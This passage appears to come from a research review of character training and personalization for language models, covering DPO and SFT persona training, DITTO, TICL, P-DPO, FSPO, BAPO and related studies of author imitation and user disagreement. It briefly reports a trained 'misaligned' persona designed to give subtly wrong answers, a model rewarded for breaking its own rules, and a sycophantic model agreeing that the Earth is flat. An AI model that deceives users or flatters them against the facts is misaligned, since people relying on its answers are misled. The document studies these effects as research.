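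A likely reason is that Qwen's developers had already trained it to be helpful and harmless, which supports a loving persona and works against a misaligned one. If so, a trait is most robust when the rest of the model's training supports it. Later training can also work against a trait. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* when they rewarded a character-trained 20-billion-parameter model for breaking its own rules.

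### Staying in character after an ordinary reply

A conversation can pull a model out of character without any instruction to stop. To test this, Maiya and colleagues had the original model write the first reply in its usual manner. The user then said "Tell me more," and the trained model wrote the next reply. The classifier's F1 scores for this second reply were:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
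|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on self-descriptions | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After DPO alone, the models more often copied the plain tone of the previous reply. SFT on self-descriptions improved all three models, Qwen the most. This is the clearest evidence that the second stage helps, although the extra data may explain part of the improvement. The test did not include prompted or steered models, and it covered only recovery from a single ordinary reply.

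*Side Effects of Character Training* tracked the loving Qwen through training and found a smaller role for the second stage, SFT. Much of the gain on the loving constitution came during DPO, though the final model after SFT scored highest. SFT may therefore do more to maintain a persona than to create it.

### Were the answers coherent?

A steered model can stay in character and still write badly. Maiya and colleagues show a sarcastic steered answer about vaccines that breaks down into capital letters and endless hyphenated phrases. They had GLM 4.5 Air compare pairs of answers and pick the more coherent one, given the intended traits. They kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. The fully trained models won this often:

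| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| DPO alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The result for Gemma against the system prompt has a standard error of 6.2 points, so it is consistent with a tie. Maiya and colleagues note that Gemma exaggerated its prompted personas less than the other two models did. The remaining margins are large, but the judge is again the model that wrote the chosen responses for DPO, and it may rate answers as coherent because they resemble its own. The researchers also set the steering strength by hand for each model, from 0.7 for Llama to 525 for Gemma, and a better setting might have produced fewer broken answers. They acknowledge that using models as judges risks bias and circularity, and suggest adding human raters and other judges.

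### Leading questions in PersLLM

A character with a life story can also fail by going along with a question that gets the story wrong. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersLLM*, include such leading questions in the training data, a technique they call anti-induction. A question might ask why the Sorting Hat put Draco Malfoy in Gryffindor. In the training answer, the character stays in voice and replies that Malfoy went straight to Slytherin.

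PersLLM also uses an automated form of DPO, intended to make the personality more specific and less rigid. PersLLM and Open Character Training thus both use DPO to strengthen a character, but PersLLM prepares the character for false premises about its biography, while Open Character Training prepares it for requests to drop its traits. A sarcastic assistant has no biography to get wrong, and a model that defends Malfoy's biography might still give up the role as soon as a user tells it to stop acting, since correcting a false premise is a different skill. PersLLM's evidence is stronger in one respect, because its results did well with human experts as well as on automated measures.

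### Did the models lose ability?

Maiya and colleagues report that character training does not degrade general ability, except when it trains the misaligned persona. They tested three personas on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and on four tests of common sense, science and general knowledge. The table gives the TruthfulQA scores and the average of all five tests, in percent.

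| Model and measure | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama, average | 61.2 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen, average | 61.3 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemma, average | 55.0 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 51.5 |

The misaligned persona's losses may well be intended, because its constitution encourages subtly wrong answers. The two benign personas are a better test of the claim. With Qwen, they lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA, roughly four times the standard error of the difference, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Gentleness towards mistaken users does not explain it either, since the flourishing persona is supposed to tell hard truths and lost almost as much as the loving one. Llama's losses were smaller, but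 both benign personas scored below the original model on all five tests, by 0.5 to 3.3 points.

Qwen's average nevertheless rose, because its score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, jumped from 59.5 to about 70 for both benign personas. A loving character is unlikely to have improved its common sense that much. All five tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so the jump may reflect the test format more than ability, as some of the BIG5-CHAT results probably did. The format could also partly explain the fall on TruthfulQA. Overall, there seems to have been no large general loss, but a small one for Llama and a drop in truthfulness for Qwen that needs to be checked with free-form answers. None of the tests involved programming or extended tasks.

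### Emails, other formats and larger models

*Character trained models can struggle to generalise* (May 2026) reports a replication with ten of the released personas. In chat, the same classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. These are close to the original scores of 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95, though those come from the "Tell me more" test and the new ones from single prompts.

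The same models were then tested as agents. Each had a long system prompt describing its tools, called them in a loop, and finished by sending an email. The classifier's F1 on the emails fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. Most of the recognizable character was gone, but some remained, since the original models scored about as well as guessing and the models with DPO alone scored only 0.18 to 0.26. A commenter pointed out that the agent task may not be the cause, because a model might tone down its character in any email. The classifier was also trained on chat replies, so it may have missed traits that a human reader would notice.

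In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had more success carrying a trait into new formats. They trained four Qwen and Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters to be moderately risk-averse. Instead of DPO, they used on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes the answers and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a frozen copy with the constitution in its prompt. The training used open-ended situations and none of the benchmark's menus of gambles.

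On the standard benchmark, both Gemma models came close to the prompted teacher, while the Qwen models improved much less. The order changed when Dhoot and colleagues altered the format, for example by placing the decision within a longer task or requiring a tool call. The best character-trained version of each Qwen model then made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained with SFT or DPO on the benchmark's own format. On Gemma, those simpler methods did at least as well as character training. A trait can therefore carry over from conversation to other kinds of task, but how well varies between model families. On all four models, statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than rules for particular situations, which supports the first-person style of Maiya's constitutions.

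Maiya and colleagues trained no model above 10 billion parameters, far below the size of leading assistants. Baines and colleagues used the modified method on models of up to 32 billion. The largest replication, a personal one by mo in a blog post also titled *Open Character Training*, compares sycophantic versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The trait rankings before and after training correlated at 0.42 in the smaller model and 0.70 in the larger one, so training changed the larger model's rankings less. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat, the smaller model agreed, while the larger one praised the user's curiosity but kept to the facts. The replication tested one persona with 2,000 comparisons per model, so it only weakly suggests that larger models are harder to change with the same recipe.

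### Long conversations

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests of personas use a single exchange, although a model may follow its persona at first and lose it as the dialogue continues. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models can drift from their instructions within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. A trained trait should be less affected by this, because the adapter changes the model's computation equally at every turn.

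Baines and colleagues lowered the openness of Llama 3.1 8B with either a system prompt or an adapter, then tracked it through conversations of 15 turns. With the system prompt, openness fell at first and then drifted back to its original level, while with the adapter it stayed low throughout. The experiment covered only one trait and 20 conversations per method, and the researchers did not match the methods for strength, but it is direct evidence that the effects of training can outlast those of a prompt.

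A trained character can still drift. The ordinary assistant persona also comes from training, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes how it shifts in conversations of up to 15 turns. The paper measures this shift in 100 simulated conversations on each kind of topic, using a direction in the models' activations that separates the assistant from other characters. The models stayed close to the assistant persona in coding and writing, but moved far from it when users talked through emotional problems or discussed philosophy and the self-awareness of AI. A trained loving persona might be most likely to drift in emotional conversations, where users would want it most.

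## Learning one person's writing from a few samples

Open Character Training used thousands of generated examples, but someone who wants a model to draft emails in their own voice may have only four suitable emails. SFT on so few texts easily overfits, and including them in a prompt may not override the polished, generic style that the developer trained into the model.

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization). DITTO turns fewer than ten of a user's texts, called demonstrations, into thousands of preference pairs for DPO.

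### How a few emails become thousands of pairs

DITTO trains a LoRA adapter in a loop:

1. A short round of SFT on the user's texts moves the model roughly towards their style. Training stops before the model memorizes the texts.
2. The model writes ten responses to each of the user's prompts.
3. DPO treats the user's text as the chosen response and the model's as the rejected one.
4. After ten updates, the new version of the model writes ten more responses per prompt. DPO continues on the larger collection, which now also includes pairs in which a later version's response is preferred to an earlier version's.

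The benchmark runs used 40 updates, so the model wrote four rounds of responses. The DPO reference model was always the version from step 1.

Suppose the prompt is "Tell Sam the report will be late," and the user's email is "Sam! Report's late, sorry. Thursday, promise." The first version of the model writes, "Dear Sam, I hope this email finds you well. I am writing to let you know that the report will be delayed." A later version writes, "Hi Sam, quick note that the report is running late. Sorry for the trouble!" DITTO ranks the user's email first, the later draft second and the earlier draft third, which gives three pairs.

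With four rounds of ten drafts, the same email yields 40 pairs in which it is the chosen response. Pairing drafts from different rounds yields another 600, because there are six combinations of two rounds and each gives 10 × 10 pairs. Seven texts, at 640 pairs each, would yield 4,480. Of the pairs sampled for training, 70% compare the user's text to the current version's drafts, 20% compare it to earlier drafts, and 10% compare drafts from different versions.

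Together, the 640 pairs still contain only one email's worth of information about the user. The drafts mainly add information about the model's habits. Once the model stops writing "I hope this email finds you well", new drafts show the next difference from the user's email, such as the long apology.

Ranking later versions above earlier ones assumes that the model keeps improving, which isn't guaranteed. Shaikh and colleagues found that it usually did improve, although performance dipped slightly in the second round and declined after more than six rounds.

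They also give a condition under which the trained model would do better, by the user's own standards, than the user's samples:

$$\mathcal{J}(\pi^*) - \bar{r}_E > \beta\,\bigl[D(\hat{\pi}\,\|\,\pi^*) - D(\hat{\pi}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{J}(\pi^*)$ is the highest achievable reward after the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and $\bar{r}_E$ is the average reward of the user's texts. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\hat{\pi}$ is the trained model, $\pi^*$ is the ideal one, and $\beta$ is the penalty's strength. Roughly, the trained model must be close to the ideal one. Nobody can measure how close it is for a real user, so the result shows only that improvement is possible.

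### When the samples are misleading

DITTO assumes that the user's text is better than anything the model writes. If the user dashed off the email to a close friend but normally writes to clients in full sentences, all 40 pairs still train the model to avoid "Kind regards". SFT would also teach the model the abrupt style, but DITTO actively lowers the probability of the alternatives.

The prompt did not mention a day, so the word "Thursday" in the pairs may also teach the model to make one up.

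Shaikh and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of samples matters. A language model rated how cohesive each author's texts were, and these ratings correlated at 0.42 with DITTO's improvement over prompting. They suggest sorting a person's documents by style and training an adapter for each group. However, cohesive samples can still be unrepresentative, as four hurried notes to the same friend would be.

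### Benchmark results and the user study

The benchmark covered ten student writers and ten journalists, with seven training texts per writer. DITTO and SFT were used to train Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model from 2023. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs was more like a text by the author. Given two human-written answers to the same prompt, GPT-4 picked the one by the right author about 82% of the time.

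For the user study, Shaikh and colleagues replaced this judge with the users themselves. They recruited 16 people on Twitter, many of them PhD students familiar with prompting. Each participant chose four email tasks. For two of the tasks, they supplied two emails each, either written from scratch or edited from a GPT-4 draft. For each of the other two, which served as the test, they saw one email from each of five methods and chose between every possible pair, without knowing which method had produced each one.

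The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won against the other methods, so 50% is average. "Few-shot" means the prompt contained the user's texts, and "zero-shot" means it contained only the task.

| Method | Student writing | News | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| Few-shot GPT-4 | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| Few-shot Mistral 7B | 46.9 | 40.4 | – |
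| GPT-4 with users' own prompts | – | – | 46.9 |
| Zero-shot GPT-4 | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |

DITTO's lead was statistically significant everywhere except against few-shot GPT-4 on student writing. The user study was small, though. Each method appeared in 128 of the 320 choices, but these involved only 32 emails per method.

Participants may also have liked DITTO's emails for reasons other than the match to their own style. Few-shot GPT-4 used words such as "greatly" and "appreciate" more frequently, often in stock phrases that many people dislike. Showing participants emails from a model trained on someone else's writing would have helped separate the two explanations.

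Shaikh and colleagues conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. Participants were experienced prompters and could revise their prompts repeatedly, yet their prompts did slightly worse than giving GPT-4 their four sample emails with no description of the style. The difference was only six comparisons out of 128, and the prompts did far better than no guidance. When participants wrote the sample emails, they changed nearly half of GPT-4's draft on average, so they could fix what they disliked even if they could not easily describe it.

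### Which parts of DITTO matter

Pairs that compare drafts from different versions of the model are by far the most common, but removing them lowered DITTO's win rate on student writing only from 70.1% to 68.1%. Removing the pairs that compare the user's text to earlier drafts lowered it to 63.6%. The win rate was 57.3% when the model wrote all its drafts at the start, and 45.8% when the reference model changed every round. DITTO therefore seems to depend mostly on fresh drafts and a fixed reference model. Most of the benefit of adding more of the user's texts came from the first three.

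Ordinary preference data was much less efficient. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also labeled 500 pairs of Mistral's responses. DPO on those 500 pairs did not match DITTO on the four demonstrations, probably because neither response in a pair was close to what the researcher would write. Even when the pairs came from a model already trained on the demonstrations, DPO needed more than 500 of them to match DITTO. This test involved only one person.

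Training on seven texts took about 15 minutes with DITTO and 2 minutes with SFT. DITTO also damaged unrelated skills. A model trained on one author's texts solved 13% of problems on a coding test, compared with 31% for the original model. Sending coding requests to the original model avoided this drop.

### TICL: learning from failed attempts in the prompt

In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea behind DITTO to work without training. Their method, TICL, also uses fewer than ten texts per user. (This Cho is not the first author of FATE-5.)

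TICL starts with a prompt that contains some of the user's texts. It holds one text back and has the model write its own response to the same task. The model then explains how its attempt differs from the user's text in features such as length, punctuation and word choice. For the email to Sam, it might write, "The author uses fragments and no formal greeting. Cut the first sentence." TICL adds the attempt and the explanation to the prompt as an example of what to avoid, unless the model judges the attempt to be consistent with the user's style. It repeats this process over all the texts and uses a small validation set to choose which version of the prompt to keep.

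The explanations matter more than the failed attempts. With Claude 3 Sonnet, a judge preferred TICL's output to the author's real text in 54.5% of comparisons on student writing. Removing the explanations lowered this to 46.0%, and removing the failed attempts as well lowered it to 43.5%. A model can therefore do some of the describing that participants in the DITTO study found difficult. But the finished prompts do not transfer well between models. GPT-4o did worse with Claude's TICL prompt than with plain examples, presumably because the prompt corrects Claude's mistakes rather than GPT-4o's.

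### Is the comparison with DITTO fair?

Cho and colleagues ran TICL on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, both from 2024, but ran DITTO on Mistral 7B, as in the original DITTO work. GPT-4o judged which output was closer in style to five of the author's texts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each method beat DITTO.

| Method | GPT-4o, student writing | GPT-4o, news | Claude, student writing | Claude, news |
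|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 9.0 | 21.0 | 12.0 | 54.0 |
| Few-shot | 42.5 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 86.5 |
| TICL | 53.0 | 82.5 | 79.5 | 91.5 |

The headline figure of 91.5% is the highest of the four TICL results, which average 76.6%. Most of the advantage comes from the larger models, since ordinary few-shot prompting already beat DITTO in three of the four columns. TICL added 5 to 10.5 points.

Another problem with the news results is that Claude beat DITTO 54% of the time without being given any of the journalist's work. Cho and colleagues suspect that some of the articles had leaked into Claude's training data.

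They also selected the ten authors in each dataset whom the judge identified most reliably. This makes the verdicts more dependable but limits the results to people with a consistent style. Before the comparison, they discarded DITTO's broken or repetitive outputs, which helped DITTO.

The comparison is useful for choosing between prompting a large model and training a small one, but it is not a fair test of prompting against training, because each method ran on a model that suited it. TICL did poorly on Mistral 7B, which kept imitating the examples marked as bad, and Cho and colleagues did not try DITTO on a larger model. In Shaikh's benchmark, DITTO beat few-shot prompting by a wide margin when both used Mistral 7B, but that model is weak at learning from long prompts.

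### Have stronger models closed the gap?

If language models are reliable judges of style, stronger base models have narrowed DITTO's lead considerably. In Shaikh's benchmark, DITTO was far ahead of few-shot GPT-4 on news, but in Cho's, few-shot GPT-4o and Claude both beat DITTO on news. Claude with TICL beat the authors' real texts slightly more than half the time. An imitation can't be more like an author's writing than the author's own text, so the judge probably could no longer tell them apart.

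Tools built to identify authors give less favorable results. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, imitate 400 ordinary writers, given five texts by each. Software trained to decide whether two texts have the same author attributed at least 94% of the imitated news articles and emails to the writer being imitated, but only 50% to 66% of the Reddit posts and 17% to 21% of the blog posts.

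Even the high scores partly reflect content. The prompt summarized the text to be written, and models given no examples of the author's writing still passed about 93% of the time on news and 85% on email. Examples helped more on blogs, where they roughly doubled a very low score.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models available in January 2026. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with an unusually consistent style and gave each model three reviews by one person at a time. An imitation succeeded if authorship software rated it as similar to the originals as two texts by the same person usually are. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

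Gemini's lead came largely from copying. For each type of prompt, including one that explicitly told the model not to copy, its reviews contained about 700 exact matches with sentences in the samples. Gupta and Ishihara found 58 exact matches when they compared the reviewers' own texts.

These low scores may partly reflect general signs of machine writing rather than a failure to capture a person's style, and newer models may do better. Even so, the large difference between these results and Cho's suggests that a method's apparent success depends heavily on how researchers measure style.

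Adding more examples to the prompt does not seem to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found little change between two and ten examples. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested up to 20 excerpts per author and found that performance peaked at five. Choosing examples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations harder to attribute to the right author, perhaps because such examples show less of the author's range.

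*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o to imitate 30 living authors, which took 583 times as many tokens as prompting. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that experts' ratings of quality correlated with how faithfully the models matched an author's style, at 0.64 for prompted models and 0.39 for fine-tuned ones. The paper suggests that fine-tuning removes clichés and other signs of machine writing, which lets experts judge quality separately from style.

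More text is not always enough, though. *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) used SFT to train four Qwen2.5 models to turn AI-edited paragraphs back into one scientist's prose, with 414 of the scientist's paragraphs as targets. Five language models rated the rewrites as sounding 22% less like AI on average. But a classifier gave them only a 51% to 53% probability of being the scientist's own writing, and measures such as sentence length and punctuation hardly moved towards the scientist's habits. Chakravorty distinguishes making text sound natural from recovering a personal style, and the models mostly just made the text sound natural.

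### Learning from users' edits

People who use a writing assistant often correct its drafts, which creates training data without extra work. DITTO can use the corrected text as a demonstration. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) also uses the original draft. An edit can provide an SFT target (the corrected text), a DPO pair (the corrected text preferred to the draft), or a cost (the amount the user had to change).

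They tested SFT and DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, with another language model playing users who had hidden preferences. "Thorough" users corrected everything they disliked, while "partial" users corrected only some of it. The training data had 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails, far more than one person would normally supply. The table shows how much a thorough user still had to change after training, relative to the length of the response, so lower is better.

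| Method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, SFT lost nearly all its benefit when the edits were partial. If a user fixes only the greeting of an email, SFT also learns to reproduce the stock phrases the user left alone. DPO learns only that the edited email is better than the draft, so it is less sensitive to what the user leaves unchanged. But when the edits to summaries were thorough, DPO did worse than no training. Its models also tended to repeat themselves.

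No method was best in every case. The approach in the last row tries the different trained models during use and increasingly favors the one whose responses need the least editing. Misra and colleagues found that it had the smallest worst-case shortfall, though only by a very small margin.

Real edits can also add information that was not in the model's input, like the "Thursday" in the email to Sam. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analyzed 30,000 medical notes that an AI product had drafted and clinicians could edit. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained such information, such as something the clinician had observed but not recorded. Training on these edits could teach a model to invent medical facts.

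Because real clinical edits are private, Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on simulated edits to hospital summaries. SFT on the raw edits brought the summaries closer to those written by clinicians but also added unsupported content. Filtering out the unsupported edits largely avoided this problem and kept much of the improvement. The researchers also removed edits that reflected an individual clinician's taste, because they wanted a model that worked well for everyone. Training a model for one clinician would require keeping those edits.

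## Learning the preferences of users who disagree

DITTO and TICL fit a model to one writer at a time. An assistant with many users usually has a single set of weights that its developer trains on everyone's choices together, which causes problems when users want opposite things. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user (here called Ann) prefers a formal answer and another (Ben) prefers a casual one.

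Let $m$ be DPO's margin for this pair, which is $\beta$ times the formal answer's log-ratio minus the casual answer's. Together, the two users' choices add this to the loss:

$$-\log \sigma(m) - \log \sigma(-m)$$

Before training, $m$ is zero. Ann's choice pushes it up and Ben's pushes it down, each with a weight of 0.5, so they cancel. The total loss is also lowest at zero, so the average loss on this pair stays at 0.693 however long training lasts, and the model learns neither preference.

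When the groups are unequal, the model favors the larger group's preference. Suppose seven users in ten prefer the formal answer. The loss is then lowest where $\sigma(m)$ = 0.7, which requires a margin of 0.85. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by 8.5 nats, so training multiplies the odds of the formal answer over the casual one by about 4,800. The model can therefore give the formal answer almost every time, even though only 70% of users prefer it.

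In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe pooling users' preferences as majority voting. (This Li is not the first author of BIG5-CHAT.) They note that pooling is reasonable for things most people want, such as factual accuracy, but not for matters of style.

Pooling can also favor a compromise. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) imagine three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths. The first group values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second has the reverse values, and the third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries have a higher average value than medium ones (1.33 against 1), but DPO ranks medium ones first because it orders responses by how often they win comparisons,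 and each win counts the same however much the user cares. The effect is slight in this example, since medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative.

Shirali and colleagues also note that no method can recover the average value from anonymous choices. To estimate it, a developer needs to know at least which choices came from the same person.

### DPO with a representation of each user

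Li and colleagues' method, P-DPO, gives the model this information. Each user has a set of ten learned vectors, which the model reads before the prompt as if they were ten extra tokens. Training adjusts these vectors and the model's weights together. Write $\Delta_u$ for the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's when the model has user $u$'s vectors. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\alpha \log \sigma(\beta \Delta_u) + (1-\alpha) \log \sigma(\beta \Delta_{u_0})\bigr]$$

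Here $u_0$ is a generic user whose vectors are trained on everyone's choices, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The margin can now be positive with Ann's vectors and negative with Ben's, and it stays at zero only with the generic vectors. New users get the generic vectors.

Li and colleagues tried two ways of building the vectors. The first adds a personal offset to the generic vectors. The second mixes a shared set of 10 or 100 components, so training has to learn only the proportions for each user, which suits people who have supplied few choices.

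In a controlled test, Li and colleagues simulated ten users, seven who always preferred the longer of two summaries and three who always preferred the shorter. P-DPO wrote long summaries for the seven and returned empty responses for the three. Li and colleagues count the empty responses as a success, because they are the best possible responses for someone who always wants less text. The result is also a warning, since a real person who picks the shorter summary still wants a summary.

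They then trained Llama 3 8B on PRISM, the dataset of real people's conversations. In 62% to 66% of comparisons, GPT-4o, playing the users, judged P-DPO's answers to be at least as good as pooled DPO's. This test had only 76 samples from 20 users, and a tie counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good methods could each score above 50%.

### What 530 of the real users preferred

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 participants two years after the original study and had each of them compare four models without knowing which was which. Three were the original Llama 3.1 8B, the same model after pooled DPO, and the same model after P-DPO with the participant's own vectors. The fourth was a Llama model of 8 or 70 billion parameters with a prompt that described the participant. On each of four topics, participants wrote an opening message, picked the best of the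 four replies, continued all four conversations, and then rated them from 0 to 100.

| Model | First reply chosen | Rating, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled DPO | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Prompt describing the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on people's choices, even without identifying who made them. Adding that information gained 1.5 points out of 100, which was statistically significant, but the difference in final rankings was not significant. The prompted models did worst largely because they wrote the shortest replies, and Kirk and colleagues caution that larger models with better prompts would probably do better.

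After the researchers adjusted for length, P-DPO kept a significant advantage over the original model, while pooled DPO lost more of its advantage. They take this as a sign that the vectors capture something specific to each person. Giving some participants another person's vectors would have tested this more directly.

They suggest that pooled DPO may already personalize a little, because people with different tastes ask about different things. A model can learn what people who ask about religion tend to like without knowing who is asking.

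Kirk and colleagues also repeated the study with GPT-4o playing each participant. Given a person's four real conversations, it picked that person's favorite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favorite 69% of the time. Averaged over all participants, the simulated rankings were close to the real ones, but they put pooled DPO ahead of P-DPO. Simulated users can therefore show that one model is much better than another, but they are unreliable for detecting small differences or predicting what a particular person wants.

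### FSPO: learning from a few choices in the prompt

P-DPO has to train a new user's vectors before it can personalize. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, avoid this with few-shot preference optimization. The model reads a few of the user's earlier choices in its prompt, and training teaches it to use them on a new question. With $C_u$ for those choices, the main version's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(h_\theta(x, C_u, y_w) - h_\theta(x, C_u, y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

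This is the loss of identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, with the user's choices added. IPO targets a fixed gap between the log-ratios, such as 5 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user from the choices and then answers with that description in its context.

Training requires many users, so Singh and colleagues had language models invent them. The first descriptions of these users had too little detail to determine their preferences. When GPT-4o repeatedly judged the same pair for the same invented user, its choices had an entropy of 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss. The researchers added details to the descriptions until the entropy fell to 0.13. They also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, because the method relies on users having something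 in common.

They trained Llama 3.2 3B and tested it on general questions from 1,500 simulated users. FSPO beat the original model 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% with the written description. Ordinary IPO reached 72.4%, so a good part of the improvement didn't depend on personalization.

In a study with 50 real people, participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time and to an SFT model's 72% of the time. This shows that training on invented users can help real ones. But the study did not compare FSPO with ordinary IPO, so it doesn't show how much the participants' own choices contributed. PRISM-X suggests they may have contributed little. The questions were also harmless requests for recommendations.

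In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) report a similar figure. Their method describes each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared reward functions and estimates the weights from ten responses. People preferred its answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

### BAPO: keeping what the model already knew

Fitting a model to one kind of user can damage what it learned earlier. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *BAPO*, traced part of the damage to a gap in DPO's loss, which covers only the chosen and rejected responses. (This Lee is not the first author of the work on TRAIT.) The answer that the model would have given before personalization, $y_b$, appears nowhere in it, and they found that this answer became less probable during training. Base-anchored preference optimization adds a penalty when that happens:

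$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BAPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda \max\Bigl(0,\ \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\Bigr)$$

They set $\lambda$ to 5. If the old answer's log-probability falls by 2 nats, the penalty is 10, far more than the 0.693 at which the DPO loss starts. If the old answer becomes more probable, there is no penalty.

Lee and colleagues trained a separate copy of Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, for each of several preferences, such as concise or friendly answers. For the six style preferences, DPO lowered the average honesty score from 80.3 to 76.0 and harmlessness from 89.7 to 87.9. BAPO kept honesty at 80.6 but did not improve on DPO's harmlessness. The damage from DPO varied a good deal with the preference. Training for friendly answers lowered honesty the most, while training for concise answers did more harm to knowledge of the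 humanities.

BAPO helped much less on Gemma-2B. DPO on the style preferences lowered the average score for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 67.4 to 63.9, and BAPO recovered only 0.3 points. The anchor can also work against the user, because someone who wants a different kind of answer may dislike the old one.

### Eight ways to predict what a user will prefer

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight approaches on the same data. Almost all are reward models, which score answers rather than write them. The researchers built them on Llama 2 7B and measured how often each picked the response the user preferred.

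They first measured how much the users in each dataset disagree. They called a pair controversial if any user dissented, and highly controversial if at least 30% differed from the majority. They also calculated how often each user agreed with the majority, and called a user a minority if they agreed less than 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Users | Controversial | Highly controversial | Match with majority |
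|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated, with opposed tastes | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated by reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 real annotators of summaries | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The next table gives the accuracy of each approach with the most training data, in percent.

| Approach | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51 | 62 | 65 |
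| One model trained on pooled choices | 49 | 74 | 64 |
| Pooled model with the user's ID in the prompt | 50 | 72 | 61 |
| Separate model for each user | 80 | 86 | 62 |
| Learned user vectors, as in P-DPO | 86 | 88 | 68 |
| Variational preference learning (infers a hidden user variable) | 62 | 74 | 64 |
| Group preference optimization (learns to adapt from examples) | 51 | 81 | 59 |
| Retrieval of the user's three most relevant choices | 48 | 51 | 49 |

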